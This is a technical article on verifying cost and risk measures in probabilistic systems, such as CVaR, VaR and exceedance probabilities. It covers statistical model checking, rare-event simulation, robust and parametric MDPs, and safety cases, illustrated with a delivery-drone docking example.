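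Simulation requires a fixed policy, so if the model leaves choices open, the simulator has to make them. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, made these choices uniformly at random when they tested their methods on MDPs. For the drone, this would mean taking each route half the time, which gives a probability of 0.0029 of needing more than 20 units. Always taking route A gives 0.0043, so the simulated result does not guarantee that the probability is this low under every policy.

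### A band around the whole distribution

In 2025, Budde and colleagues extended statistical model checking from means to other measures, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Let F(x) be the true probability that a run costs at most x, and let F̂(x) be the share of the k simulated runs that do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two curves differ by at most

Δ = √( ln(2/δ) / (2k) )

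at every x simultaneously. This gives a band of half-width Δ around the simulated curve. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and Δ is 0.136 after 100 runs, 0.043 after 1,000 and 0.0014 after a million. Halving the width takes four times as many runs.

The upper edge of the band, F̂ + Δ, is the lowest-cost distribution compatible with the sample, and the lower edge, F̂ − Δ, is the highest-cost one. For any measure that respects stochastic dominance, such as VaR or CVaR, the values at these two edges are lower and upper limits on the true value. Variance doesn't respect stochastic dominance, and the paper leaves it to future work.

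If the band is correct, all these limits are correct too. An engineer can therefore report ten measures, or choose them after looking at the data, and still be 95% confident that every interval is correct. Ten separate intervals would generally each need a confidence level of 99.5% to give the same guarantee.

### Which limits approach the true value

The limits on an exceedance probability always approach the true value as the number of runs grows. For the other measures, the result depends on the shape of the distribution and on whether costs have a known maximum:

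| Measure of cost | Lower limit | Upper limit if costs have no known maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | Approaches the true value | Approaches the true value |
| VaR | Approaches the true value | Approaches the true value, except at some jumps |
| Mean | Approaches the true value | None |
| CVaR over the worst runs | Approaches the true value | None |
| Entropic risk | Approaches the true value | None |

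VaR has an upper limit only if Δ is at most 1 − α, which takes 18,445 runs at level 0.99. On route B, the true VaR at that level is 18 units. If the sample matches the true distribution, the upper limit reaches 18 after about 461,000 runs. At level 0.992, where the VaR jumps, the true VaR is still 18, but the upper limit stays at 20 or more however many runs are made, because the lower edge of a correct band is always below 0.992 at 18 units.

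The band puts no upper limit on the mean cost, because its lower edge never rises above 1 − Δ and the remaining share Δ of runs could have arbitrarily high costs.

Budde and colleagues prove that both limits for CVaR approach the true value even when costs are unbounded. But they define CVaR for rewards, where low outcomes are bad, so it is the mean over the lowest share of outcomes, and very high outcomes don't affect it. For a cost, the worst runs are the highest ones, and the band puts no limit on those.

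The result therefore doesn't carry over to costs. Let L be the mean cost of the cheapest share α of runs. Then

E[X] = α · L + (1 − α) · CVaR_α(X).

The band gives an upper limit on L once there are enough runs. It cannot give one on CVaR, because that would also put an upper limit on the mean, which is impossible. The same argument applies to the cost form of entropic risk, which is never below the mean. The paper again uses the reward form, which gives almost no weight to very high outcomes.

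An engineer who needs an upper limit on CVaR therefore has to know more about the costs. Cleaveland and colleagues assume a known maximum cost when they bound CVaR, but not when they bound VaR. Suppose the drone on route B gives up after 20 docking attempts, so that no run costs more than 12 + 40 = 52 units. The true CVaR at level 0.99 is 20 units. If the sample matches the true distribution, a million runs give a lower limit of 19.4 units and an upper limit of 24.6. With 100 million runs, the upper limit falls to 20.5.

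Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, assume instead that very high costs are at least exponentially rare. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) allows heavier tails if a suitable moment is finite. These results show how quickly the estimate improves with more runs, but their formulas contain constants that depend on the unknown distribution, so an engineer can't calculate them from simulated runs alone.

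For a finite Markov chain, a limit on the mean is possible in principle. Budde and colleagues (2024) derive one from the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward. They find a run length beyond which the remaining cost hardly affects the mean. But for a chain with only five states and a smallest probability of 0.05, that length is over 500 million steps, so they treat the result as a proof of possibility rather than a practical method.

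### A model with 17 billion states

Budde and colleagues added the new measures to MODES, a statistical model checker in the Modest Toolset. It can also export the simulated distribution function and its band. Their largest example is the coupon benchmark, with 17 billion states, for which MODES gave these intervals:

| Measure | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of draws | At least 10.08 | At least 11.82 |
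| VaR at level 0.3 | 9 to 11 | 10 to 11 |
| Mean of the lowest 30% | 4.56 to 10.14 | 7.28 to 9.21 |

The widths correspond to a confidence level of about 95%. A thousand runs are remarkably few for a model of this size, but the last two rows describe the better runs. A safety engineer would ask about the worst 1%, for which 1,000 runs give no upper limit.

### The price of a rare event

Suppose an engineer wants to show by simulation that a run on route B needs more than 20 units with probability at most 0.002. The true probability is 0.0016, so the confidence band can extend at most 0.0004 on each side. A band that narrow takes about 11.5 million runs at 95% confidence.

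Testing only this one probability is much cheaper. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval for this purpose. In its one-sided form, the upper limit is the failure probability at which a sample with so few failures, or fewer, would have a chance of only 5%. In 35,000 runs on route B, the drone should run out of energy about 56 times, and 56 failures put the limit just below 0.002. (The textbook formula based on the normal distribution suggests that 27,000 runs are enough, but it is too optimistic here.)

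These figures assume that the sample contains exactly the expected share of failures. About half the time it will contain more, and the test will be inconclusive. For a 90% chance of a conclusive result, the engineer needs about 100,000 runs with the single test and 12.4 million with the band.

The difference arises because the band has the same width everywhere, so it has to be wide enough for probabilities near 1/2, where the random error of a simulated share is largest. At a probability of 0.0016, the standard error is about a twelfth as large. The band is therefore good for seeing the overall distribution, but a strict chance constraint needs its own test.

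With no failures in k runs, the Clopper–Pearson limit u satisfies (1 − u)^k = 0.05, so u is approximately 3/k. To show that the probability of failure is at most one in a billion, the engineer needs about three billion runs without a failure. If each run takes a second, that is 95 years of processor time. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion runs. Even if the true probability of failure is only one in ten billion, the chance of at least one failure in three billion runs is 26%. The band would need almost two billion billion runs to establish the same one-in-a-billion limit.

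### Intervals that are wrong too often

Many tools calculate confidence intervals that miss the true value more often than they should. In one example in the 2024 paper by Budde and colleagues, the mean depends on an event with probability 1/1,000. A sample of 500 runs misses this event 61% of the time, and the usual normal interval is then far too low. The nominal 95% interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time.

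A second mistake is to keep simulating until the interval looks narrow enough. A sample that gives a narrow interval has often missed some outcomes, so stopping there makes a wrong result more likely. In one paper's tests on 44 benchmark problems, a common method of this kind had a nominal confidence level of 95%, but only 72% of its intervals were correct on one of the problems. Of the ten tools in the same paper's survey that let users specify a precision for probabilities in advance, only two used a method with a proven guarantee.

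The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand. Budde and colleagues also describe a procedure with planned stages. The first stage uses half the permitted error probability δ, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, while the total number of runs grows from n to 4n to 9n. The total error probability never exceeds δ, so the engineer can stop after any stage.

Cleaveland and colleagues' VaR formula allows even more freedom, although they don't present it this way. Its margin is wide enough to remain valid if the engineer checks the results after every run. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.095 after 1,000 runs, about twice the band's 0.043.

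### Making failures more common

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs needed by concentrating on those that might fail. One approach, importance sampling, changes the model's probabilities to make failures more frequent. To correct for the change, it weights each run by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the changed one.

On route B, for example, the engineer could raise the probability of a failed docking attempt from 0.2 to 0.5. Four failures in a row then have probability 1/16 instead of 0.0016. Each such run has weight (0.2/0.5)⁴ = 0.0256, and 1/16 × 0.0256 gives the original 0.0016. To show that the original probability of four failures is at most 0.002, the engineer only has to show that their probability in the changed simulation is at most 0.002/0.0256, or 0.078. If the sample again contains the expected share of failures, this takes about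 850 runs instead of 35,000.

The method assumes that every failure in the original model can still occur in the changed one. On route A, most drones that run out of energy have met a headwind, so an engineer might simulate only headwind flights and give each a weight of 0.1. The estimate would be 0.004, but the true value is 0.0043, because drones in calm air sometimes fail five times in a row. More runs would neither correct nor reveal the error. If the engineer simulates a calm flight once in 1,000 runs, the estimate is correct on average. But each calm failure then has a weight of at least 900 and hardly ever appears, so most samples still give too low an estimate.

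Good probabilities are harder to choose for a large system than for the drone, so adaptive methods use earlier samples to adjust them. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate results for failure probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵, which is still far above one in a billion. An accurate estimate also needs a valid confidence interval, which is difficult to obtain when weights are large. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold for a finite number of runs.

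### Splitting promising runs

Importance splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged. When a run gets closer to failure, the simulator saves its state and starts several new runs from there. On route B, the engineer could simulate 1,000 first docking attempts, then 1,000 second attempts from states in which the first one failed, and so on up to the fourth. About a fifth fail at each stage, so multiplying the four failure rates gives an estimate of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 for the probability that all four attempts fail. This takes 4,000 simulated docking attempts, while ordinary simulation needs about 49,000 for the same precision.

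Splitting works only if the rare event develops through several less rare steps. The drone's rare 1,000-unit fault happens in a single step, so there is no earlier point at which to split the run.

The simulator also needs an importance function, which scores each state by how close it is to failure. For docking, the number of failed attempts is enough. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) describes finding a good function as very difficult in general. Automatic methods often just count the steps left before failure.

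Counting the steps to failure works badly when failure depends on timing. In *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*, Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026) consider a backup power supply and a mains connection that together fail only if their components fail in a particular order. On the shortest path to failure, the backup has to fail twice almost as early as possible, while the mains has to last almost as long as possible. Two states can be the same number of steps from failure even if the timers in one of them rule out this path. Their method takes into account which times are still possible and ends runs that can no longer fail before the deadline. The simulator also has to split runs at the right points, because most runs never reach the failure if there are too few points, and the simulator spends most of its time on copies if there are too many.

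Budde and colleagues say that their new measures can be combined with rare-event simulation in MODES, but they don't prove that the band remains valid. The inequality requires independent runs with equal weight. Importance sampling gives runs different weights, and splitting starts several runs from the same state, so those runs aren't independent. Both methods therefore need their own confidence intervals.

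As Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, exhaustive model checking has no difficulty with rare events. The forward algorithm needs only four docking attempts to find the probability for route B, and would need no more if that probability were one in a billion. If the part of a system that determines a rare failure is small enough, an engineer can compute the probability of that failure exactly and simulate only the rest.

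## Do the guarantees hold when the model is wrong?

Exact calculation and simulation both describe only the model of the drone. On route B, the exceedance probability of 0.0016 is correct only if each docking attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, attempts fail independently, the flight uses exactly 12 units, and each attempt uses exactly 2. If one of these assumptions is false, using a smaller ε or simulating another million runs will not correct the result.

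### Why the tail is more sensitive than the mean

Suppose docking succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8. The effects on route B are very uneven:

| Measure | Docking succeeds with 0.8 | Docking succeeds with 0.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean energy | 14.5 | 14.86 | +2.5% |
| VaR at level 0.99 | 18 | 20 | +11% |
| CVaR at level 0.99 | 20 | 22.3 | +12% |
| Probability of needing more than 20 units | 0.0016 | 0.0081 | five times as high |

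The mean still meets the specification of 15 units, but the exceedance probability is now four times what the 0.998 requirement allows. Route B's exceedance probability is the fourth power of the docking failure probability, so multiplying the failure probability by 1.5 multiplies the exceedance probability by 1.5⁴, or about 5.

A larger safety margin would make the engineer's figure much less reliable, even though the drone would be much safer with or without the error. With a 32-unit battery, the drone could make ten attempts, and the same error would raise the exceedance probability from 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of 58.

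The exceedance probability is more sensitive to some of the model's probabilities than to others. On route A, a 10% increase in the probability of a headwind raises it by 9%, while a 10% increase in the docking failure probability raises it by 24%. An engineer with a limited test budget should therefore spend more of it on docking. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (2014) finds that a chain's long-run distribution can also be extremely sensitive to some transition probabilities and insensitive to others.

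### Where the errors come from

The most common source of error is a lack of data. If 80 of 100 test attempts succeed, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure probability runs from 0.127 to 0.292. Route B's mean is then between 14.3 and 14.8 units, which is precise enough for most purposes, but its exceedance probability is between 0.00026 and 0.0073, a 28-fold range.

The engineer needs about 3,500 attempts, or about 2,800 flights, to show with 95% confidence that route B meets the 0.998 requirement, assuming that exactly a fifth of the attempts fail. Counting empty batteries directly would take about 35,000 flights. The model requires far fewer only because it assumes that attempts fail independently.

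That assumption may be wrong. Suppose ice forms on the docking port on one flight in ten, and each attempt fails with probability 0.65 on those flights and 0.15 on the others. The first attempt still fails on a fifth of all flights, so an engineer who looks only at first attempts would use 0.2 in the model. But the true exceedance probability is 0.1 × 0.65⁴ + 0.9 × 0.15⁴ = 0.018, eleven times the model's figure. The mean barely changes, at 14.7 units. The solution is to include the ice in the model's state.

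Conditions also change after testing. If the battery's capacity falls from 20 units to 18 as it ages, the exceedance probability rises to 0.008, about as much as it does when the probability of docking successfully drops from 0.8 to 0.7.

The error rate of a neural network that interprets sensor data can change with the light or the weather. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore builds a separate probabilistic model of the network for each environmental condition, using sensor readings collected under that condition.

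### Checking every model within an interval

Instead of a single estimate, an engineer can give the model checker an interval for each uncertain probability. The result is an interval MDP, a special case of a robust MDP, in which the probabilities may lie anywhere in a given uncertainty set. The model checker assumes that an imaginary opponent chooses the values that are worst for the controller. For the mean cost, this adds a maximum to the Bellman equation:

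x(s) = min over actions a of max over allowed P of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) ].

This proves that the true mean cost is no higher than the result if the true probabilities lie in the set. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives the equivalent guarantee for rewards, where the worst-case value is a lower bound.

Much of the research on robust MDPs studies this mean. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026), for example, looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case expected discounted cost. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (2026) notes that with this objective, neither the controller nor the opponent benefits from remembering the past.

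The same method works for a chance constraint if the state includes the energy counter described earlier. If the docking failure probability is between 0.127 and 0.292, the worst-case probability of violating the constraint on route B is 0.0073. This proves that the constraint holds with probability at least 0.99, but does not prove it for 0.998.

With the counter, the model checker can also compute the worst-case expected excess over a fixed budget, which gives an upper bound on CVaR. A budget of 20 units gives an upper bound of about 22 units on the CVaR at level 0.99 for every failure probability in the interval.

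### What a CVaR limit already protects against

CVaR can itself be read as a worst case over models. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) explains that it equals the worst mean an opponent can produce by changing the probabilities of whole runs, without increasing any run's probability by more than a fixed factor. At level α, this factor is 1/(1 − α), or 100 at level 0.99.

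On route B, the opponent reaches the CVaR of 20 by making the first two docking attempts fail and the third fail with probability 0.8. After that, it leaves the failure probability at 0.2. The drone's state is the same before each attempt, so the opponent has to remember how many attempts have failed. Grand-Clément shows that such memory is necessary in general, so an ordinary robust MDP, where the opponent sees only the current state, can't always reproduce CVaR.

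A CVaR of 20 therefore guarantees a mean of at most 20 even if the model underestimates some runs' probabilities by a factor of 100. Errors can exceed this factor because they multiply along a run. If docking fails with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2, runs with 13 or more attempts are over 100 times as likely as in the model. The guarantee also covers only the mean under the changed probabilities, not the tail.

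### When the worst case is too pessimistic

In the usual robust model, the opponent chooses the probabilities for each state and action independently. This independence, called rectangularity, keeps the calculation manageable, but it lets the opponent combine probabilities that never occur together.

Suppose headwinds are more common on cold days, while the docking port is less reliable on warm ones. On the coldest day, a headwind and a docking failure each have probability 0.2. On the warmest, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3, and both change evenly in between. An interval model lets the opponent combine a headwind probability of 0.2 with a failure probability of 0.3, which gives an exceedance probability of 0.0199 on route A. No day has both of those probabilities, and the true maximum is 0.0112, on the warmest day.

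A parametric model keeps the connection between the two probabilities by writing both as functions of a single unknown temperature. The engineer can divide the temperature range into pieces and use an interval model for each piece. With two pieces the bound falls to 0.0156, and with four to 0.0134. Every temperature in the range belongs to one of the pieces, so the bound is still proven for the whole range.

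Another way to restrict the opponent is to limit how often the probabilities may deviate from their usual values. If a gust can raise the docking failure probability from 0.2 to 0.6 on any attempt, the worst-case exceedance probability on route B is 0.6⁴, or 0.13. If only one gust can occur per flight, it is 0.6 × 0.2³ = 0.0048. The model checker handles this limit by storing the number of deviations so far in the state. When a controller has choices to make, however, the method assumes that the controller can observe the actual probabilities after each step, which Grand-Clément calls an important limitation.

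### Games that preserve the whole distribution

Of three papers from 2026 on uncertain models, only one covers distributional measures. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, prove that rectangular robust MDPs are equivalent to games in which two players take turns. (PO stands for "partially observable", meaning that the controller can't see the full state.)

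The translation splits each step into two moves. The controller chooses an action, and then the opponent chooses a corner of the set of allowed probabilities. For docking, the corners are failure probabilities of 0.127 and 0.292, and the opponent can produce any value in between by choosing randomly from the two.

Corresponding strategies in the two models have the same distribution of total reward, up to a constant factor. Any measure that depends only on the distribution therefore carries over, including the mean, mean-variance, CVaR and entropic risk. The result holds for the total over a fixed number of steps, the total without a step limit, the discounted total and the long-run average.

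These results describe computational difficulty and don't provide a tool. For total reward without a step limit, comparing any of the four measures with a threshold is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. For CVaR and mean-variance in robust MDPs, Latha and colleagues leave open how much harder the problem might be. If the controller can't see the full state, no algorithm can solve the problem in every case.

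### Certificates from sampled models

The other two papers cover only probabilities and expected rewards, in parametric models too complicated for an exact formula. Route B's exceedance probability has a short formula, but in larger models such a formula can have exponentially many terms. If the controller has choices, the formula can also change wherever a different policy becomes optimal.

Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, fit a simple polynomial instead. They sample parameter values, run a model checker on each resulting model, and choose the polynomial whose largest error λ over the samples is smallest. With confidence 1 − η, the polynomial is then within λ of the true value for all but a share ε of the parameter values. The number of samples this takes is

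ℓ ≥ (2/ε) · ( ln(1/η) + m ),

where m is the number of coefficients plus one. With ε and η both 0.05 and three coefficients, 280 models are enough, however many states each of them has.

A strict requirement raises two difficulties. First, λ can be large. It is 0.082 for a linear formula in the example of a cloud service that repairs or moves failed requests, about 40 times the exceedance probability that the drone's requirement allows. Second, the excluded 5% of parameter values may be the dangerous ones. If the docking failure probability can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, the excluded values could be those above 0.29. Chi and colleagues say that the guarantee does not hold for every parameter value without further verification. They also search the range for extreme values, but can bound the search's error only if they assume a limit on how fast the result changes with the parameters.

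In *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026) ask how many random parameter values an engineer has to test to find every requirement that can fail. They use "risk" to mean the expected number of requirements whose violations remain undiscovered, not the cost in the tail. If a requirement fails for a share s of the parameter values, the probability that k tests all miss the failure is (1 − s)^k. Ten tests miss it about 6% of the time when s = 25% and about 90% of the time when s = 1%.

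The method first fits a polynomial for each requirement to mark the parameter values where that requirement may fail. For numerical reasons, the experiments used a modified fit, and the paper does not claim that the theoretical guarantee covers it. Instead, the researchers drew 256 new parameter values and checked each one exactly. For 27 of the 28 requirements, the marked region contained every violation they found, which shows that it misses violations for at most 3.1% of parameter values. The limit for the other requirement is 4.1%.

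Between 9 and 13 tests were then enough to reduce the expected number of undiscovered requirements to 0.1. But every requirement in these benchmarks failed for at least about a quarter of the parameter values, and safety engineers usually look for much rarer problems. The researchers also drew the values uniformly rather than from operating data.

### Neural networks that interpret sensor data

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies interval models to automatic emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when a neural network detects it. Modeling this requires the probability of detection at each distance, which nobody can derive from the network itself.

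The method divides the distance into bins and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each. With 20 bins and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.75%. Detection becomes more likely as the car gets closer, so the average rate in a bin may be too high for its far end. To allow for this, the researchers fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen each interval by the amount the curve changes across the bin. PRISM then computes the lowest and highest probabilities of avoiding a collision.

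In a test with a simulated detector, these limits contained the observed safety probability for every bin width tried. Without the widening, they contained it only for very narrow bins. The usual method, which treats the observed detection rates as exact, failed in similar ways.

The researchers prove that the limits are correct with the chosen confidence if the widening is large enough. They report that this assumption largely held in their case studies, but leave studying it theoretically to future work. The method covers the probability of a safety property, not a cost distribution.

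The model also assumes that detection depends only on the car's state, and this may be the weaker assumption. If a network misses an obstacle in one image with probability 0.1, the model predicts that it misses five images in a row with probability 10⁻⁵. But if one obstacle in 100 is of a kind the network never recognises, the true probability of five misses in a row is at least 0.01, and testing on more images of ordinary obstacles would not reveal this.

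### Chance within a run and ignorance about the model

Even someone who knew the exact docking failure probability could not predict whether the next attempt would succeed. Uncertainty about the probability itself is different because it affects every flight in the same way and more data can reduce it.

Averaging over both kinds can hide a bad case. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a new docking port works as designed, with a failure probability of 0.15. Otherwise it has a defect, and the failure probability is 0.35. There are three ways to calculate route B's exceedance probability:

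| Calculation | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|
| Use the average failure probability, 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| Average the exceedance probabilities of the two cases | 0.00196 |
| Assume the defect | 0.015 |

The first two results meet the 0.998 requirement. But if the defect exists, about 150 of every 10,000 flights run out of energy, compared with about 5 if it doesn't. No fleet would experience the average of 20. The engineer should therefore report both a limit on the exceedance probability and the confidence that it is correct. Here the limit of 0.002 holds with only 90% confidence.

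### Rechecking during operation

An operator can keep counting failed docking attempts after the drone enters service and repeat the check with the new data. For route B, the check takes no time. For a larger model, the engineer can calculate a formula in advance or run the model checker between flights.

If the failure probability rises to 0.3 and 30% of new attempts fail, the operator needs about 70 attempts, or about 50 flights, to show with 95% confidence that the drone no longer meets the 0.998 requirement. Showing this takes longer if the operator checks after every flight, because repeated checks need wider confidence intervals.

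Old data can also hide the change. If the operator adds 21 failures in 70 new attempts to 200 failures in 1,000 earlier ones, the combined rate is 0.207, and the drone still seems to meet the requirement. Using only recent attempts avoids this but makes the interval wider. Either way, the result applies only to the conditions in which the operator collected the data and may not hold in tomorrow's weather.

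### What a safety case has to argue

When a model checker verifies a requirement, it proves that the requirement holds in the model. A safety case must also show that this result applies to the real system, and several steps in that argument need their own evidence.

The model has to include every relevant hazard. If the engineer left out the rare 1,000-unit fault, no interval around the docking probability would reveal it. The engineer should also document in the safety case where each probability comes from, how much data supports it and under what conditions they collected that data. They need to justify independence separately, for example with tests that record whole sequences of attempts. The energy costs should be upper limits that still hold for an old battery, and the drone has to run the same controller as the model.

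Very small probabilities are the hardest to defend. Suppose a calculation gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hidden common cause raises the true probability to 10⁻⁵. The overall probability is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, and more than 90% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the overall figure.

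Choosing a controller that depends on fewer assumptions often helps more. The earlier policy, which docks fast until 4 units remain and then docks slowly, keeps route B within 20 units whatever the failure probability of fast docking. Even at a failure probability of 0.3, the mean is 14.96 units, just within the specification. The safety case then has to focus on slow docking. If slow docking fails once in 100 attempts, the drone runs out of energy with probability 0.0004 when fast docking fails with probability 0.2, and 0.0009 when it fails with probability 0.3. Both satisfy the 0.998 requirement.
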